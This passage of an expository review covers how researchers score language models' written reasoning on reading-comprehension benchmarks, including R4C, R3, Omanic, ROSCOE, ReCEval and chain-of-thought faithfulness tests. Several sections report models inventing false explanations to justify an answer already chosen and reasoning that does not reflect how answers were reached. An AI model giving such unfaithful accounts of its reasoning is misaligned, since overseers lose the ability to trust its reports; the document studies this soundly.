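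Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from how models structure their reasoning rather than from uncertainty about the answer. The results show that supplying the answer doesn't reliably fix the flaws, but they don't establish the cause, because ROSCOE's combined score could miss improved logic if the wording stayed much the same.

### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation for the harm is distraction, where a model uses a fact because it resembles what the question asks for. The clearest evidence is that the unconnected fake paragraphs lowered Mixtral's score by 17 points, even though they didn't form a complete chain to a wrong answer. Complete chains usually did more harm, and distraction doesn't explain this difference, which suggests that models sometimes followed the false steps as well.

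Another possible cause is that a model copies the last answer it reads. Garcia tested this by moving the wrong answer from the end of a solution to a heading above the question. With the answer in the heading, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it 2% of the time, down from 59% when it came last, and answered 94% of the problems correctly. In a related test with answers at the end, replacing the wrong answer with a neutral sentence eliminated the error. The error therefore depended on both an explicit answer and its position near the end.

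A model can also make an early mistake and reason correctly from there. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer. Phi-3-mini, another small model, got 80% of the problems right when given the intact solutions, and about 70% when Garcia corrupted the middle or the end. With a corrupted beginning it got only 3%, less than the 23% it got without any solution.

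Models also make this kind of mistake in their own reasoning. One of Ye and Durrett's questions is about a manga series that has 24 volumes, according to the context, but a fake paragraph gives 64 for a different title. InstructGPT wrote in its explanation that the series had 64 volumes and then answered 64, so its answer followed from a false explanation. On adversarial HotpotQA, 91% of InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers, but only 80% were true to the text.

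The last possibility is that a model chooses an answer and then writes whatever would justify it. The best evidence comes from the synthetic task, when InstructGPT had to answer before explaining. Its explanations supported its answers 95% of the time, but only 52% of them agreed with the statements it had read. Judging by the published rates, about nine in ten of its wrong answers came with a false explanation. When it explained first, its explanations agreed with the statements more often (73%) but supported its answers less often (65%).

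This pattern fits a model that invents facts to support an answer it has already given, although the model could also have misread the statements before answering. The study by Ling and colleagues can't show whether newer models work backwards in this way, because it supplied only correct answers. A model that reasoned its way to the answer and one that worked backwards from it would reach the same conclusion. Supplying wrong answers would separate the two, because only the second model would have to distort its reasoning to support them.

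## Scoring the reasoning steps as well as the answer

Exact match and F1 score only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full marks, and the score doesn't show whether a model worked the answer out or picked it and then looked for reasons. Some researchers therefore want to grade the reasoning steps too. Such a grade could mean that the written steps are sound or that they produced the answer. These are different, because a model that picks its answer first can write the same steps as one that worked it out.

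In the DROP question about which kicker kicked the most field goals, the answer is John Kasay, who made three to Matt Prater's one. A model could pick Kasay because his name appears most often, then write out a correct count that had no effect on its answer. Another model could write that Kasay made four field goals and Prater none, and conclude from these wrong counts that the answer is Kasay.

A grader can check either count against the passage. To find out whether a model used its count to reach its answer, researchers have to alter the reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes.

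### Benchmarks that record the intended steps

HotpotQA's supporting-sentence score was an early attempt to grade more than the answer, but one sentence can state several facts. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that describes *Return to Olympus* as an album by the rock band Malfunkshun. The question depends only on Malfunkshun being a rock band, so a model that marks this sentence as support may not have used that fact.

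R4C asks for the facts themselves, each written as two things and the relation between them. Crowd workers wrote three such derivations for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions. A program scores a model's derivation as follows:

1. Pair each of the model's steps with a different step in the reference derivation.
2. Score each pair from 0 to 1 by how few letters someone would have to change to turn one into the other.
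3. Add up the scores for the best set of pairs.
4. Divide the total by the number of model steps for precision, and by the number of reference steps for recall.

In one example, a model's three steps score 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8 against a five-step reference. These sum to 1.9, so precision is 1.9 ÷ 3, recall is 1.9 ÷ 5, and F1 is 0.475. The model's final score is the highest it gets against any of the three references.

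New derivations by qualified workers scored only 75.6 F1, because people word the same relation differently. A simple program that took the main verb and the phrase after it from each marked sentence, without using the question, scored 55.4. Comparing characters also gives wrong facts too much credit. "1947" and "1948" differ in one character out of four, so the wrong year still scores 0.75.

*R3* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) records the reasoning for more than 60,000 DROP questions. Each record lists operations from a fixed set, the passage spans they apply to, and how these lead to the answer. For "How many field goals over 40 yards were made?", the operations are "filter" and "count". In the passage about Prater and Kasay, filtering would keep the kicks of 43, 44 and 42 yards, and counting would give 3. Validators accepted about 96% of the records, but the paper reports no model scores.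 A fixed set of operations makes marking easier, but a model could use valid reasoning that doesn't match the record, such as subtracting the number of shorter kicks from the total.

*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) turns the reasons behind answers into multiple-choice questions, which avoids having to compare texts. It takes 943 questions from a benchmark based on graduate admission exams and adds 3,003 about why each option is right or wrong. The best model score was 80.3% on the original questions and 65.7% on the new ones, about 11 and 17 points below people. Models had the most trouble explaining why a wrong option was wrong. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier. The same kind of question would suit CosmosQA, where the right answer is only the most plausible of four.

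### Where four-hop chains break

*Omanic*, the benchmark of four-hop questions, has an answer for every hop. Gu and colleagues extended two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata and at least one calculation, and ten students spent about 300 hours checking them. One question breaks down like this:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
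3. How many different three-person committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish political party dates from 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The table shows the share of four-option questions that three models answered correctly, first directly and then with written reasoning. Each sub-question came with the right answers to the earlier ones.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Full question |
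|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

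Every model does worst on the last hop. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining several facts, but the models already had the earlier answers. The last sub-question may simply be harder. In the example, the model has to do a subtraction and then recall a party from its founding date.

Earlier mistakes explain little of the models' errors on the last hop. When models answered directly and relied on their own earlier answers, they got the last hop wrong 33.0% of the time on average, only 4.7 percentage points more than when they had the correct ones. Missing facts have a greater effect on whether models answer the full question correctly. Written reasoning helped most when a model could answer all four sub-questions, and it didn't help when the model got three of them wrong.

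A model can sometimes answer a question without using every recorded hop. The options in the example are four Irish parties, so a model can skip Shaw. Omanic also tests the hops as separate questions and doesn't score the steps a model writes when it answers the full question. It can show that a model lacks a fact, but not how the model reached a particular answer.

### ROSCOE

Recording the steps is expensive, and a model may use different steps from those recorded. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of automatic measures, most of which need only the source text and the model's own steps. To test the measures, the researchers had GPT-3 write reasoning for 195 CosmosQA questions, 210 DROP questions and samples from two other datasets. They also used existing model-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Five experts then marked the errors. The researchers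 had found it hard to get accurate marking from crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour.

| Error type | What is wrong | CosmosQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The reasoning lacks something the answer needs | 99 | 109 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't follow | 48 | 20 |
| Factuality | A detail doesn't match the source | 44 | 19 |
| Commonsense | The model gets general knowledge wrong | 18 | 3 |
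| Redundancy | A true step isn't needed | 15 | 25 |
| Hallucination | The model invents something irrelevant or wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Grammar | The wording is faulty | 8 | 8 |
| Repetition | A step repeats an earlier one | 3 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | 0 | 2 |

About half of the solutions lacked a step, which is hard to detect by examining the steps that are there.

One of ROSCOE's measures has the name "faithfulness". Researchers often use this word for whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer, but here it means closeness to the source. A program turns every step and source sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and can fall to −1. For a solution with *N* steps, let *cᵢ* be the cosine between step *i* and the source sentence nearest to it:

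faithfulness = (1/*N*) × Σ (1 + *cᵢ*) ÷ 2

For the CosmosQA question about the blogger who needs help getting dressed, a model might write two reasoning steps. The first, that someone dresses the blogger every morning, nearly copies the passage and has a cosine of 0.9, so it scores 0.95. The second, that adults dress themselves unless something prevents them, has a cosine of only 0.2 and scores 0.6. Deleting the second step would raise the average from 0.775 to 0.95, although only that step connects the passage to a disability. The measure can therefore penalize the outside knowledge that CosmosQA was built to require.

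Other ROSCOE scores are meant to avoid this by also comparing the steps with a reference solution. The hallucination score is 1 minus the largest value of (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) among the steps, where *a* is a step's closeness to the source and *b* is its closeness to the reference, both from 0 to 1. If the reference contains a similar remark about adults, *b* might be 0.95, and with *a* at 0.6 the step scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.98. An invented step with 0.6 on both would score 0.84. Another score measures whether the model left out commonsense steps that are in the reference. But neither CosmosQA nor DROP came with reference solutions, so Golovneva and colleagues couldn't test these scores on either.

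They measured agreement with the experts by a statistic called Somers' D. A value of 1 means that every solution with an error scored lower than every solution without it, and 0 means no relation. These are the results for scores that need no reference:

| Comparison with the experts | CosmosQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, best measure | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Overall quality, best measure | 0.18 | 0.22 |
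| Overall quality, faithfulness | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Factual errors, faithfulness | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.50 |
| Missing steps, best measure | No significant agreement | 0.21 |

The figures in the first row are from the paper's summary of results for these datasets. They come from comparing the steps with each other for overlap, which is very different from judging whether an argument works. Agreement on overall quality was weak, even for the best of many measures.

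Closeness to the source helped identify factual errors on DROP, but not on CosmosQA. This fits the dressing example, because a step that departs from a DROP passage is usually a mistake, while on CosmosQA it may supply a premise the passage leaves out. The evidence is limited, since only 19 of the DROP solutions contained factual errors.

### ReCEval and language models as graders

A step can resemble the passage without following from it. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) instead measures whether each step is correct and whether it brings the answer closer. To judge correctness, it splits a step into premises and a conclusion. A model trained to compare sentences estimates whether the premises imply the conclusion, and whether the conclusion contradicts the source or an earlier step.

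To score informativeness, another model estimates the probability of the answer before and after each step. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one. A step that raises the probability of "John Kasay" from 0.2 to 0.8 scores log 4, while one that only repeats an earlier step should score about zero. The calculation uses the evaluated model's answer even if it is wrong, so a persuasive step towards a wrong answer still counts as informative. On each measure, a solution gets the score of its worst step.

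ReCEval's scores matched the experts' ratings on DROP slightly better than the ROSCOE measures did (0.22 against 0.20 for overall quality, and 0.54 against 0.51 for factual errors). Fewer than a fifth of these DROP solutions had more than one step, so they were a poor test of how well ReCEval scores multi-step reasoning. Prasad and colleagues didn't test it on CosmosQA, and they warn that it may not suit inferences that rely heavily on unstated knowledge.

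A language model used as a grader has some everyday knowledge, so it could accept the step about adults dressing themselves. In a small test on 50 solutions, Prasad and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to estimate whether steps contradicted what came before. GPT-3.5 did about as well as the specialized model, with a Somers' D of 0.86 to that model's 0.89 for invented steps, and 0.91 to 0.88 for negated ones.

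However, the researchers had inserted these errors themselves, and a model's own errors seem harder to detect. ReCEval's correctness measure scored 0.89 on made-up statements that had been inserted, but only 0.28 on those that experts found in solutions to school mathematics problems. Giving a grader the correct answer may not help much. In the 2026 study by Ling and colleagues, doing so hardly improved models' ability to find inserted errors.

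### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Even a perfect grader of this kind would only establish that the steps are sound. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model with 175 billion parameters used its steps. They had it reason about multiple-choice questions, then interfered in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer.
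- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.

The table shows results for four of the eight tasks. The middle columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
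|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA, logical reasoning | 26% | 31% | 1.0 points |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 12% | 23% | −4.7 points |
| ARC Easy, school science | 2% | 7% | 0.8 points |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer without its reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its steps without benefiting from them. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, and the dots didn't help. Larger models generally depended less on their written reasoning.

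If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the model didn't need the remaining steps. Those steps may still describe how it reached the answer, just as a model may have used a paragraph it could have done without. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision can still be accurate.

Some of these results have changed with newer models. In Greenblatt's experiments, a list of numbers after each question helped Gemini 3 Pro answer two-hop questions without any written reasoning. The numbers were as meaningless as the dots that failed to help in 2023. Some of the gain from written reasoning could therefore come from the extra computation, so a gain doesn't prove that the model used the content of its steps.

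But extra computation is unlikely to explain everything. Greenblatt's models still failed at four-hop questions when they had to answer immediately, while the models tested on Omanic answered many more four-hop questions correctly when they could reason in writing. Written steps are more likely to have produced the answer when a model can't reach it without them. Current models can answer many two-hop questions immediately, so a clear two-step explanation is weak evidence of how they reached the answer.

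The results also depend on how researchers alter the steps. In 2026 experiments on small models, Garcia found that corrupting the end of a solution did far more damage when the end stated the answer. A fairer test would remove that statement first, then change an earlier step, such as the number of field goals Kasay kicked, and check whether the final answer changes to match.
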